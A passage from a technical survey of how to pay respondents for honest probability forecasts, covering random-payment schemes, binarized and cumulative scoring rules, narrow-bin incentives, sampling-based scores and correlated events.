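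Paying for one random answer requires a weaker assumption, that nobody chooses a gamble when another available one is at least as good however the random draw turns out, and sometimes better. Lying is such a gamble, because a respondent who lies on one question gets something she likes less if the draw picks that question, and what she would have got anyway if it picks any other. Healy and colleagues prove that, under this assumption alone, paying for one random answer is essentially the only method that ensures truthful answers. They prove the corresponding result for paying for every answer, under the assumption that method requires. Yet Healy's *Incentive Compatible Experiments* cites a 2011 survey of researchers' practice, in which 56 per cent paid for every decision and only 25 per cent for one at random.

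The assumption about dominated gambles can still fail. In an experiment by Brown and Healy, people chose between a risky and a safe option in each row of a list. In row 14, 52 per cent took the risky option when any row might count, compared with 70 per cent when they knew that only row 14 would count. When the rows appeared on separate screens in random order, the figures were 59 and 56 per cent respectively. Healy concludes that questioners should separate the decisions. Putting each candidate on a separate screen is easy, but doing so for a hundred rows per candidate is less practical.

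Random payment also gives people who dislike unknown odds a way to hedge. If a respondent takes the bet on each of three candidates and the questioner picks one of those bets at random to pay, her chance of winning is exactly one third, whatever the true odds. Healy and Stelnicki looked for this behaviour using two jars of red and blue objects, one with a known mix and one with an unknown mix. People chose which jar to bet on for red and which for blue, and the unknown jar paid slightly more. Of those asked both questions, 15 per cent chose the unknown jar both times, but only about 2 per cent did so and also described their chance of winning in a way that fits hedging. Healy therefore does not consider hedging a serious problem.

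Truthfulness in this sense doesn't guarantee that answers match beliefs. A respondent who would say 0.347 for B if that were the only question will also say 0.347 when the questioner pays one answer at random, whether or not that is their belief. The questioner also needs a payment that gives the respondent a reason to answer each question honestly on its own.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that if respondents may not be risk-neutral, no payment that depends only on the report and the outcome can guarantee honest probabilities, so the questioner has to add some randomness to the payment.

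In binarized payment, the score sets the probability of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2009) do this in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* by drawing a random number and awarding the prize if the respondent's error is smaller than that number. For the joint rule, the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and the error is the squared distance D, so the chance of winning is 1 − D/2. With a $10 prize, the honest report (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives an 81 per cent chance of $10 if A wins, 61 per cent if B wins and 51 per cent if C wins. These chances replace sure payments of $8.10, $6.10 and $5.10.

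The respondent can now end up with only two amounts, so her expected utility is

u(0) + [u(prize) − u(0)] × (overall chance of winning)

The shape of u no longer matters, provided the respondent prefers the prize to nothing. She maximizes her overall chance of winning, and the proof for risk-neutral people applies with that chance in place of the average payment. The average cost to the questioner doesn't change. Hossain and Okui point out that the method works for whole distributions. With separate questions, the questioner can add up the scores to set the chance of a single prize, or pick one answer at random and use its score. If the questioner offers a separate prize for each answer, risk aversion matters again, because the respondent may win none, some or all of them.

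In a laboratory experiment, Hossain and Okui found that people reported a known probability more accurately with binarized payment than with money payments. When people reported an average instead, the two methods did equally well, as the theory predicts. But in 1999, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink had found that paying in lottery tickets moved people further from risk-neutral behaviour than paying in money.

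Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, also found that binarized payment improved reports. Students watched a cage of 100 red and white balls spin and then reported the probability of drawing a red one. A quadratic rule determined how much money 68 of them received, up to $50, and how likely the other 70 were to win $50. The reports of those paid in money were on average 14.2 points away from 50, compared with 18.7 for the others. Their average distance from the true percentage was also larger, at 15.2 points compared with 12.8. Binarized payment seems to have removed some of the pull towards 50, but most of the error remained, presumably because it is hard to count spinning balls.

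### Correcting the reports afterwards

A questioner who knows how a respondent feels about risk can pay in money and correct the distortion later. In a method Offerman and co-authors published in 2009, each person first reports probabilities for events with known odds. If she says 74% when the probability is 80%, the questioner reads her later answers of 74% as 80%. For three or more states, the questioner can also invert the formula for the best report by dividing each reported probability by the value to her of an extra dollar in that state, then rescaling the results to sum to one. With square-root utility, reports of (0.465, 0.311, 0.224) convert back to beliefs of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

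Harrison and colleagues made such a correction in their 2012 experiment. They estimated risk aversion from choices between gambles made by other students from the same population and used it to adjust the reports of those paid in money. In three of the four sessions, the corrected probabilities were 30.2, 62 and 70.8 per cent, compared with average reports of 26.8, 65.8 and 75.8 per cent under binarized payment. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that differences of several points could have gone undetected.

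The questioner can also build the correction into the payment. If the respondent has square-root utility, the questioner pays $10 times the square of (1 − D/2). The respondent's square root cancels the square, so honesty is again best. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, shows that this is not enough if people also distort probabilities when they make decisions. Many people treat small chances as larger than they are, and large chances as smaller. If the rule is tailored only to their utility, they report the distorted probabilities. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula for the distortion, with its parameter at 0.7, someone who believes an event is 80 per cent likely reports about 68 per cent. Binarized payment avoids this problem as long as respondents apply the distortion to their overall chance of winning, because a larger chance still seems larger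 to them.

Armantier and Treich add that calibration makes a laborious procedure longer and that its results may depend on the events used. Their own subjects would have needed different corrections for simple and complicated dice events.

### Why choice lists need the weakest assumption

Binarized payment requires the respondent to combine her own beliefs with the stated chances. If she reports her beliefs as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), she has to weight the chances of 81, 61 and 51 per cent by those beliefs to get an overall chance of 69 per cent. Healy calls this subjective-objective reduction. A person who dislikes unknown odds may fail to do it. She may prefer to answer one third for each candidate, which gives her a 66.7 per cent chance whoever wins, over a 69 per cent chance that depends on her own guesses.

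In a choice list, she only picks the option she prefers in each row and never has to make this calculation, so the list gets truthful answers from anyone who avoids dominated gambles. Healy proves that binarized quadratic payment, in all its rescaled versions, gets truthful answers only from people who satisfy reduction, and that all such people also avoid dominated gambles. He ranks lists higher because they work for everyone the binarized rule works for, and for others as well.

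This is an argument for separate questions, since each list concerns only one event. The questioner should pay for one row of one candidate's list. If she pays for one row from every list, the respondent can again reduce his risk by collecting tickets on several candidates. The drawback is that the list is a version of Karni's mechanism, so it has the same weak incentive and extra cost.

Lists also measure something slightly different from a belief in the everyday sense. They find the known probability of winning that the respondent considers as good as a bet on A, which is how Healy defines a belief. If she dislikes unknown odds, she may switch at 45 per cent for A when she thinks its chance is 50, and her answers for all the candidates may add up to less than one. People who enjoy a particular bet may instead switch at a probability above the chance they give it. *Belief Elicitation When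 More Than Money Matters* notes that people may prefer betting on their own performance to betting on a random device with the same odds, which makes them seem more confident than they are. A loyal party member might similarly prefer a bet on her own candidate.

*A mechanism for eliciting a probability distribution* (Qu, 2012) extends Karni's mechanism from a single event to a whole distribution, so the questioner can rely on the weaker assumption without asking for each probability separately. The simplest way to do this is for the respondent to state all the probabilities at once and for the questioner then to draw one candidate and one random number. The questioner compares the number with the probability reported for that candidate and awards the bet or the lottery ticket as before. An honest list gives the respondent the option she prefers in every possible draw, and it meets the requirement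 that the answers sum to one. But the requirement doesn't strengthen the incentive, which remains M/(2n) times the squared distance.

### When the respondent has other money at stake

All these methods assume that the respondent's other income doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose she will receive a $5 bonus from elsewhere if A wins, and the questioner pays her up to $10 under the quadratic rule for her probability that A will win. With square-root utility and a belief of 50 per cent, she does best to report 45 per cent, because extra money is worth more to her if A loses. With a $20 bonus, she does best to report about 37 per cent.

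Armantier and Treich gave some of their subjects a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred. Both bonuses lowered the probabilities they reported, especially for likely events, and the larger bonus lowered them more. The effects were smaller than the theory predicted. With the larger bonus, for example, risk-averse subjects should have understated every probability, but their reports for unlikely events hardly changed.

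Other subjects received 2,000 francs and could bet any part of it on the event. In theory, if a winning bet returns double the money, a risk-averse person reports 50 per cent over a range of beliefs. Her bet depends on how likely she thinks the event is, but her report serves as insurance and doesn't reveal her belief within that range. In practice, reports still varied somewhat with the event's likelihood, but subjects who could bet staked large amounts on likely events and reported lower probabilities for them than subjects who couldn't bet.

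Binarized payment and Karni's mechanism don't solve this problem. Hossain and Okui cite a result by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can recover the probability if the respondent has a stake and the questioner does not fully know her utility function. Armantier and Treich add that Karni and Safra also proved it impossible with a known utility function if the questioner cannot observe the stake. The problem arises under either format, for example when an election forecaster owns shares in a company that A has promised to subsidise.

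In a laboratory, the questioner usually controls the other payments and can separate them from the payment for predictions. If people play a game and also predict what their partner will do, she can toss a coin to decide whether to pay for the game or the prediction. Or she can match each person with two partners and pay for the game against one and the prediction about the other.

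## When there are many states

An election has only a few states, but next year's inflation or the price of oil can take a continuous range of values. A questioner usually divides the range into bins and treats each bin as a state. The respondent assigns a probability to each bin, and the questioner scores the list as before. With n bins, the joint rule's incentive is n/2 times as strong as that of separate scores, so asking about each bin separately becomes very expensive. But the joint rule has a problem too, because the narrower the bins are, the less a respondent loses by putting her whole distribution in the wrong place.

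### How narrow bins weaken the incentive

De Haan proved this for the quadratic rule. Let f be the density of the respondent's beliefs, meaning the curve whose area over any interval is the probability she gives to that interval. Let g be the density she reports. In a narrow bin of width w, her belief is about w × f and her report about w × g, so the squared difference is about w² × (f − g)². Halving the width divides this by four in each bin but only doubles the number of bins, so the total halves. Adding up over the bins gives

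expected loss ≈ (M/2) × w × ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx

The integral is the area under the squared gap between the two curves. It doesn't depend on the bins, so the loss is proportional to the bin width.

De Haan's main example has a range from 0 to 200 and a respondent whose beliefs follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. Suppose she reports a curve of the right shape but centres it on 115. For two normal curves with standard deviation σ whose centres are d apart, the integral is (1 − e^(−d²/4σ²))/(σ√π), which here is 0.0083. The formula then gives a loss of 4.2 per cent of the payment cap with bins of width 10, 0.42 per cent with width 1 and 0.04 per cent with width 0.1. At width 10 the exact figure is 4.0 per cent, because wide bins blur the two curves slightly. Under Karni's mechanism, applied bin by bin, the loss is smaller again by a factor equal to the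 number of bins. With a $10 cap, the mistake costs her:

| Bin width | Number of bins | Joint quadratic rule | Karni's mechanism for each bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 67 cents | 6.7 cents |
| 10 | 20 | 40 cents | 2 cents |
| 1 | 200 | 4.2 cents | 0.02 cents |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.42 cents | 0.0002 cents |

De Haan also simulated 100,000 elicitations for each method and bin width, with reported means from 70 to 130 and reported standard deviations from 1 to 100. At widths of 1 and 0.1, the expected payments under the quadratic rule and Karni's mechanism barely changed with the report, so a respondent could report a badly wrong mean or standard deviation and earn nearly as much as an honest one.

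De Haan states the theorem for any misreport, but the proof covers only reports that come from a fixed smooth curve. Reports that concentrate probability in a few bins still lose a lot of money, however narrow the bins. With bins of width 0.1, a respondent who put all her probability in one bin would still lose about half the cap. A more likely error is to think in round numbers. If she spreads her probability correctly but puts all of it on the bins that contain multiples of 10, she loses about 93 cents. That is over 200 times what she would lose by moving the whole curve 15 units, though few questioners would want to penalize the rounding more than the shift.

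These expensive spikes also explain why the incentive fades. The questioner's payments have to range from zero, for a respondent who is certain of one bin and wrong, to the cap, for one who is certain and right. Smooth reports all earn about half the cap, whatever happens, so a misplaced curve loses little. To make it cost 40 cents at width 0.1, the questioner would have to raise the cap from $10 to about $950, and the average payment to about $475.

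She could instead reject any report that puts more than 5 per cent on any unit of the range, which limits a bin of width 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The term 2rᵢ in the quadratic score can then be at most 0.1 × w, and the sum of squared reports at most 0.05 × w. The scores therefore fit in a band whose width shrinks in proportion to w, as the loss does. If she scales the scores up so that the band fills the whole $10, the misplaced curve costs 55 cents however narrow the bins are. But she can no longer record the beliefs of anyone whose normal curve has a standard deviation below about 8, and an expert may well be that confident.

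The simplest remedy is to use fewer bins. Ten bins of width 20 raise the loss to 67 cents, and for many purposes they describe a belief this spread out in enough detail. The questioner loses detail within each bin, and the answers depend more on where she puts the boundaries, because respondents tend towards giving every bin the same probability.

### Scoring cumulative probabilities

If the states have a natural order, the questioner can keep narrow bins and change what she scores. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, start from a question with two answers: will the value be at most u? The respondent's whole distribution implies a probability for this, R(u), which is the sum of her reports for all the bins up to u. The questioner scores R(u) with the two-outcome quadratic rule, repeats this for every threshold u, and pays on the average:

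payment = M × [1 − average over thresholds of (outcome − R(u))²]

The outcome is 1 if the value turned out to be at most u and 0 otherwise. If the respondent's true cumulative probability is F(u), she loses (F(u) − R(u))² on average at each threshold, so

expected loss = M × average over thresholds of (F(u) − R(u))²

Only an honest distribution makes every term zero. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call the version that covers every point on a scale the continuous ranked probability score, and suggest it as a possible standard for forecasts of numerical quantities. Meteorologists were already using the version for ordered categories, the ranked probability score.

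Narrower bins don't weaken this incentive, because cumulative probabilities don't shrink with the bins. In de Haan's example, the honest probability of a value up to 110 is 75 per cent, but the respondent who centres her curve on 115 implies 37 per cent. That 38-point gap is the same with 20 bins or 2,000. Extra bins add thresholds, but the questioner averages over them. The misplaced curve costs 21 cents with bins of width 10, and 20 cents with width 1 or 0.1. The ordinary quadratic rule gives the stronger incentive against this mistake when the bins are wider than about 5, and the cumulative rule does when they are narrower.

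The cumulative rule also pays more for a near miss than for a distant one. Suppose a central bank can cut, hold or raise its interest rate, and it chooses to raise. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, the reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) earn the same, because both gave the rise 20 per cent and the other two numbers are swapped. The cumulative rule pays more for the second report, which put more probability on the neighbouring outcome, a hold. A respondent who is certain of a single value loses money in proportion to how far off she is. On a scale from 0 to 200 with a $10 cap, she gets $9.90 if she misses by 2 and $6 if she misses by 80. The report made of round numbers, which cost 93 cents under the ordinary rule, costs less than 1 cent under the cumulative rule.

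That tolerance is a drawback if the questioner cares about fine detail. Wrongly moving ten percentage points from one bin to the next changes only one cumulative probability, so with 20 bins it costs the respondent half a cent, compared with 10 cents under the ordinary rule. Someone whose beliefs have two nearby peaks has little financial reason to report both. The cumulative rule also pays more. The honest respondent in de Haan's example earns about $9.60 on average, compared with $5.92 under the ordinary rule with bins of width 10, mostly because she is almost certain to be right about thresholds such as 20 and 180.

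Matheson and Winkler reduce this waste by letting the questioner weight the thresholds. If the questioner counts only those between 50 and 150, the cost of the misplaced curve doubles to about 41 cents and the payment for an honest report falls to about $9.15. The respondent then has no incentive to say how her probability is spread below 50 or above 150, so the questioner has to be confident that she doesn't need to know.

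### Separate questions about thresholds

Cumulative scoring makes the incentive exactly the same whether the questioner asks for the whole distribution or asks about each threshold separately, with the same cap and the same average cost. To ask separately, the questioner can pose a question for each threshold ("How likely is the value to be at most 90? At most 100?"), draw one at random, and pay up to M for that answer. Matheson and Winkler point out that paying for one random threshold gives the same expected payment as paying the average over all of them, though they prefer to pay the average.

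With bins, the questioner had to pay even the worst coherent forecaster for many easy answers. Thresholds avoid this guaranteed payment because a coherent forecaster can be wrong about every one. If she is certain of the lowest bin and the value lands in the highest, she earns nothing on any threshold. Her answers can still be incoherent, for example if she gives a lower probability to "at most 100" than to "at most 90".

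Asking about thresholds instead of separate bins improves Karni's mechanism even more. With one random threshold, the mechanism gives half the incentive of the quadratic score, so reporting the misplaced curve costs about 10 cents at any bin width. With 200 separate bins, the same report costs a fiftieth of a cent. A questioner who wants to rely on the mechanism's weaker assumptions about risk should therefore ask about thresholds if the states have an order.

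She can also fix the probabilities and ask for values, as in Kiefer's method. Matheson and Winkler build a second family of rules this way, from what they call the newsboy problem. A newsboy who orders too few papers loses sales, and one who orders too many has papers left over. The best order is a particular quantile of demand, meaning the value that demand has a given chance of not exceeding, and the costs of the two errors determine which quantile it is. Scoring every quantile this way elicits the whole distribution. If the costs are linear and the questioner averages equally over all quantiles, the penalty is exactly half the continuous ranked probability score, so the two families overlap, although Matheson and Winkler describe them as completely different.

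### Random partitions

De Haan's own solution, the Random Partitions method, pays a fixed prize or nothing:

1. The questioner announces how she will randomly cut the range into groups, and each group into subgroups.
2. The respondent reports her distribution, and the questioner makes the cuts.
3. When the true value is known, the questioner finds the group that contains it.
4. Within that group, she finds the subgroup to which the report gave the most probability. The respondent wins the prize if the true value lies in it.

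The respondent's report determines how bets are placed for her. However the groups are cut, her best bet within a group is the subgroup she thinks most likely, and an honest report always leads to that bet, so honesty is always a best answer. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter because she gets either the prize or nothing. Matheson and Winkler recall a related suggestion that Winkler made in 1967, to score a continuous distribution on a random set of bins that the respondent doesn't know in advance.

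The incentive remains when bins are narrow because the bets are on the subgroups, whose size depends on the random cuts. In the simulations, de Haan made between one and four cuts at the first level and between four and thirty within each group. At all three bin widths, the chance of winning fell clearly as the reported mean or standard deviation moved away from the truth. De Haan found similar results for beliefs with several peaks.

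With few states, however, an honest report is not the only best answer. In de Haan's example, the beliefs about three states are (0.45, 0.3, 0.25). The questioner can compare only one state with another, or one state with the other two together. Any report that ranks the states in the same order and gives none of them more than half wins equally often, so (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) does as well as the honest report. This means a questioner can't use the method for an election with few candidates. For a continuous distribution on a range, de Haan proves that the honest report is the only best answer, provided the random cuts can produce every relevant comparison. With a finite number of bins, a report only has to get the comparisons right, but when there are many bins, such a report can't differ much from the true beliefs.

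De Haan uses the same three states to argue that two levels of cuts create a stronger incentive than one. The misreport (0.56, 0.2, 0.24) lowers the chance of winning from 58 to 56 per cent with one level and, according to the paper, from 67.2 to 61 per cent with two. But the 61 per cent figure leaves out two ways of winning and should be 65.4. The loss is then 1.8 points with two levels and 2 with one, so this example doesn't show an advantage for two levels. The second level does allow comparisons that the first can't make. In the misreport, the first state outweighs the other two combined, so no single set of cuts tests which of those two she ranked higher.

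All of de Haan's respondents were simulated. Cumulative scoring has the same resistance to narrow bins as Random Partitions, is strictly proper with any number of ordered states, and is easier to describe, so it seems the better first choice for a numerical quantity. Unlike cumulative scoring, Random Partitions also works for a long list of states with no natural order.

### What it takes to compute the score

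Sometimes there are too many states to list every probability. Azar and Micali imagine forecasting which of two parties will win each of 50 provinces, which has 2⁵⁰ possible results, or about a thousand trillion. An expert can still describe a distribution over them compactly, for example with a program that returns the probability of any result on request. She can also send a short code that commits her to every probability in advance, and later reveal any one of them with a proof that she hasn't changed it. But the quadratic score includes the sum of all the squared probabilities, so the questioner would need about a thousand trillion look-ups to calculate one payment.

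The logarithmic score needs only one look-up, but it can be infinitely negative. Azar and Micali proved that any strictly proper rule that avoids negative payments without using randomness has to look up about a quarter of all the states.

Suppose, for example, that there are 100 states and a rule looks up 25 probabilities, including that of the state that occurred. Which ones it looks up depends only on that state. We draw a line between two states if the payment in either one depends on the probability of the other. The payment in each state depends on the probabilities of at most 24 other states, so there are at most 2,400 lines. There are 4,950 pairs of states, which leaves at least 2,550 pairs with no line. By a theorem Mantel published in 1907, any set of more than 2,500 pairs among 100 points includes three points that are all paired with each other. So there are three states where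 the payment in each does not depend on the probabilities of the other two.

Take a respondent who is sure that one of these three states will occur. All the other probabilities are zero, so the payment can depend only on the probability r that she reported for the state that occurred. Call the payment s(r) and its slope s′(r). For honesty to be best, she must not gain by moving a small amount of probability from one state to another, so p × s′(p) must be the same for all three states, where p is her probability for the state. Two of the three probabilities can take any positive values that sum to less than one, so p × s′(p) must be the same number for every p. Only a logarithm has this property, and a logarithm falls without limit as p approaches zero. The rule must therefore sometimes charge the respondent, which contradicts the assumption that it never does.

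The proof relies on respondents being allowed to give some states zero probability. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry have a rule that needs very few look-ups when respondents give every state a nonzero probability. Azar and Micali show that adding a tiny probability to every state and rescaling, so that this rule can be used, can badly distort the distribution. If there are a million numbered states and a respondent is certain of number 1, adding one in a million to each and rescaling moves half of her probability to other states and raises the mean of her distribution from 1 to about 250,000.

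Azar and Micali's randomised quadratic rule removes the obstacle by drawing one probability at random. It needs only two look-ups and never charges the respondent. But the square of the drawn probability takes up nearly all of the payment range, so at the same cap the incentive is weaker than the full rule's by a factor of (n + 2)/2, or 101 for 200 bins. The rule is strictly proper, but for the 50 provinces, the worst possible misreport would lower the expected payment of an expert paid at most $10 by about two trillionths of a cent, which is too little to notice.

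Azar and Micali suggest making the expert prove that her numbers sum to 1, to guard against her doubling every probability. Their rule makes this proof unnecessary, since doubling lowers her average payment. The questioner should still reject any single number above 1, because its square could make the payment negative.

If the states have an order, cumulative scoring avoids both problems, because scoring one random threshold takes one look-up and keeps its full incentive. Matheson and Winkler's rule doesn't contradict the theorem, since it starts from cumulative probabilities. Azar and Micali reply that cumulative probabilities may be hard to get. A model that quickly gives the probability of one election result may have no quick way to add up the probabilities of all the results before it on a list, and the two sides would first have to agree on the list's order.

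### Estimating the score from samples

Drawing random outcomes from a distribution is often easier than adding up its probabilities, and two independent draws are enough to estimate the quadratic score. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) add 1 for each draw that matches the state that occurred and subtract 1 if the draws match each other. Each draw matches the state that occurred with probability rᵢ, and the two draws match each other with probability r₁² + … + rₙ², so the estimate equals the quadratic score, 2rᵢ − (r₁² + … + rₙ²), on average.

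It also makes a simple payment rule. The estimate is always −1, 0 or 1, so the questioner can pay as follows:

- the full cap M if at least one draw matches the outcome
- half of M if neither matches and the two draws differ
- nothing if neither matches and the two draws are the same

Suppose the report is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the cap is $10, and B wins. The respondent gets $10 if at least one draw is B, which happens 51 per cent of the time, and $5 if the draws are A and C in some order, which happens 20 per cent of the time. The average payment is $5.10 plus $1.00, or $6.10, exactly what the joint rule pays. The rule therefore keeps the full incentive, without losing a factor of n/2, and the questioner never has to look up a probability. However, the respondent faces a bigger gamble. Sampling also doesn't fix the weakness of narrow bins. With 2,000 of them, two draws from a smooth report hardly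 ever match each other or the outcome, so the payment is nearly always $5.

The questioner must make the draws. If the respondent chose them, she would name A and B and earn $10 with probability 0.8 and $5 otherwise, an average of $9 compared with $6.90 for honest random draws. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, explains why no rule can avoid this. Under any rule, the respondent can work out which set of outcomes has the best expected score, and she would rather report that set than a random one. The questioner also needs more than one draw, because paying for a match with a single draw is the linear rule again.

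Ferro writes about weather forecasting, where meteorologists run a model many times from slightly different starting points and treat the runs as draws from a distribution. They used to take the share of runs that predicted rain as the probability and compute Brier's score from that. With few runs, this favours overconfident models. If the true chance of rain is 25 per cent, a model with two runs gets its best average score by never predicting rain. The best rate is 17 per cent with four runs and 21 per cent with eight. The share of runs varies by chance, and the score penalises that variation as though it were error. Subtracting an estimate of the variation from the score removes the bias. For two runs, the corrected score gives full marks whenever at least one run is right.

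Shao and colleagues needed such a score because their language model, which predicts several words or word fragments at a time, can generate text but can't compute its probability. Their measure, BrierLM, compares two generated continuations with the real text, separately for stretches of one to four fragments, and takes the geometric mean of the four average scores. They checked it on conventional language models, whose probabilities are available. During training it closely tracked the usual logarithmic measure, with a rank correlation of −0.991 (negative because a lower logarithmic loss is better). This agreement is reassuring for models of this kind, but it doesn't show that the two measures would agree on a model that is badly wrong about rare words.

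For a numerical quantity, two draws are also enough to estimate the cumulative score, known as the continuous ranked probability score. This score equals the average distance from a draw to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. With two draws, the estimate is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer draw. If the range is 0 to 200, the questioner draws 95 and 108 from the report, and the true value is 112, the penalty is 4 units and the respondent gets $9.80 out of $10. The estimate is correct on average only if the draws are independent. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) explains this condition for weather models. Corrected scores of this kind, as used in *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026),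 let forecasters compare models with different numbers of runs.

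## Separate questions about events that can occur together

Rain can fall in several cities on the same day, whereas only one candidate can win an election. With k cities there are 2ᵏ combinations of wet and dry, and each combination is a state. The joint question requires 2ᵏ − 1 numbers, while separate questions require k. For ten cities, that is 1,023 numbers compared with 10.

The k numbers leave out how the events are connected. Here are three respondents who all think that cities A and B each have a 50 per cent chance of rain:

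| Belief about the two cities | Rain in both | Only in A | Only in B | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same weather | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always opposite weather | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three give the same answers to separate questions, 50 per cent and 50 per cent. A shopkeeper in A who is deciding how many umbrellas to order needs only these answers. An insurer that can pay for a flood in one city but not in two has a 50, 25 or 0 per cent chance of bankruptcy, depending on which of the three is correct, and it can't work that out from the separate answers. Wu (2025) points out in *Trustworthy AI*, a dissertation on scoring rules, that every proper scoring rule is also the payoff from some decision problem. A questioner can therefore start from the decisions she faces and ask whether they depend on single events or on combinations.

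The joint rule pays a respondent for knowing how the two cities' weather is connected. If she believes that the cities always have the same weather but reports that their weather is independent, her probability for each of the four states is off by 0.25, which costs her $1.25 with a $10 cap. Separate scores give her no reason to think about the connection.

### How the comparison of incentives reverses

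When the states exclude one another, separate scores give a weaker incentive than the joint rule because even the worst coherent forecaster gets many easy answers right. Events that can occur together, such as rain in several cities, don't guarantee any right answers. A respondent who is certain that every city will stay dry is wrong about all of them if it rains everywhere. The k scores can add up to anything from 0 to k, so the questioner can pay up to M/k for each answer, and misstating one probability by d lowers the respondent's expected payment by M × d²/k.

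To find the cost under the joint rule, suppose that rain has a 50 per cent chance in each city, independently of the others. The respondent overstates the chance for A by d and is otherwise honest. Her true probability for every state is 1/2ᵏ, which is ½ divided by 2ᵏ⁻¹. She reports (½ + d)/2ᵏ⁻¹ for each state with rain in A and (½ − d)/2ᵏ⁻¹ for each state without it. Her error is therefore d/2ᵏ⁻¹ in all 2ᵏ states, and

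squared distance = 2ᵏ × (d/2ᵏ⁻¹)² = d²/2ᵏ⁻²

The joint rule charges M/2 times the squared distance, so the misstatement costs M × d²/2ᵏ⁻¹. With a $10 cap and an error of 20 percentage points, the two formats compare as follows:

| Cities | Numbers in the joint question | Loss under the joint rule | Loss under separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| 3 | 7 | 10 cents | 13.3 cents |
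| 5 | 31 | 2.5 cents | 8 cents |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.08 cents | 4 cents |

With two cities, both formats give equally strong incentives. With three or more, separate scores give the stronger incentive, and with ten it is about 51 times as strong. As with narrow bins, the joint rule gives a weaker incentive because it spreads one error over many states. To match the separate scores at ten cities, the questioner would have to raise the joint rule's cap to $512. An honest respondent would then receive about $256 on average, compared with $7.50 under separate scores.

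Fifty per cent is the worst case for the joint rule. If the events are independent but have other probabilities, the loss from misstating one of them is

M × d² × (the product of q² + (1 − q)² over all the other events)

where q is the probability of each other event. The factor q² + (1 − q)² is the chance that two independent draws of that city's weather agree. It is 0.5 when q is 50 per cent, but 0.82 when q is 10 or 90 per cent. If every other city has only a 10 per cent chance of rain, the joint rule gives the stronger incentive with up to 14 cities.

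The joint rule also still strongly penalizes large errors about how the events are connected. A respondent who believes that all ten cities always have the same weather, with a 50% chance of rain, loses about $2.50 if she reports the ten events as independent.

### Why the logarithmic rule behaves differently

If events are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the joint logarithmic score is the sum of the separate logarithmic scores. Before the questioner converts the score into money, misstating the chance of rain in A therefore lowers the expected score by the same amount whether there are two cities or a hundred.

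A payment cap weakens the incentive, but only in proportion to the number of cities. Suppose the questioner sets a floor of 1 per cent for each city, or 0.01ᵏ for each combination. The lowest possible score is then k times as far below zero as for one city, so she has to divide the payments by k. With ten cities and a $10 cap, the 20-point error costs 1.9 cents under either format. That is less than half what it costs under separate quadratic scores, but 24 times what it costs under the joint quadratic rule. A questioner who needs the probabilities of all the combinations has a good reason to use the logarithmic rule, despite the floor.

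### Asking for some conditional probabilities

A questioner who needs to know how the events are connected, but can't ask for 1,023 numbers, can ask for some conditional probabilities. Any joint distribution can be written as a chain of conditional probabilities: the chance of rain in A, then in B for each kind of weather in A, then in C for each of the four combinations in A and B, and so on. The complete chain still has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 numbers, but the questioner can shorten it by leaving out conditions that don't matter. If the cities lie along the path of the prevailing wind, and each city's weather depends only on that of the city before it, the respondent gives one number for the first city and two for each later one, which makes 19 for ten cities. The questioner multiplies the relevant probabilities to get the probability of any combination, and the accuracy of the result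 depends on her assumption about which conditions matter.

She can score the answer to "How likely is rain in B if it rains in A?" only when it does rain in A. Otherwise she pays nothing for it, or a fixed amount that the respondent can't influence. The respondent still expects to earn the most by answering honestly, but a mistake costs money only when the condition occurs. If the condition has probability a, the answer is worth up to $1, and the respondent misstates it by e, the expected loss is a × e² dollars. An error of 20 percentage points costs an average of 4 cents for an unconditional answer, 2 cents if the condition has a 50 per cent chance, and 0.04 cents if it has a 1 per cent chance. Because dam failures are rare, an insurer that asks how likely a flood is if a dam fails gives respondents little financial reason to think carefully about their answer.

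The questioner can score an answer about the chance of rain in both cities whether or not it rains in A, but asking for this chance weakens the incentive even further. If the respondent gives the correct chance of rain in A, a, an error of e in the conditional probability becomes an error of a × e in the chance of both, which costs a² × e² dollars. With conditional questions, the questioner can also offer up to $1 for each of the two answers about B and never owe more than $1 in total, because A can't be both wet and dry.

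### Rewarding the respondent for finding out more

The cost of a misreport measures how much reason a respondent has to state what she already believes, but a questioner may care more about whether she studies the weather charts first. *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, by Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu, examines which rule best rewards that effort. The questioner knows the respondent's prior belief. She can make an effort to learn more and revise her belief before she reports. Payments must lie between 0 and M. The best rule is the one under which the effort raises her expected payment the most, because that increase is the highest cost of effort she is willing to bear.

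Suppose rain in A has a 50 per cent chance, and the charts would move the respondent's belief to either 75 or 25 per cent. Under the quadratic rule with a $10 cap, her expected payment rises from $7.50 to about $8.13, a gain of 63 cents. If the questioner instead pays $10 for correctly predicting rain or no rain, her expected payment rises from $5.00 to $7.50, a gain of $2.50.

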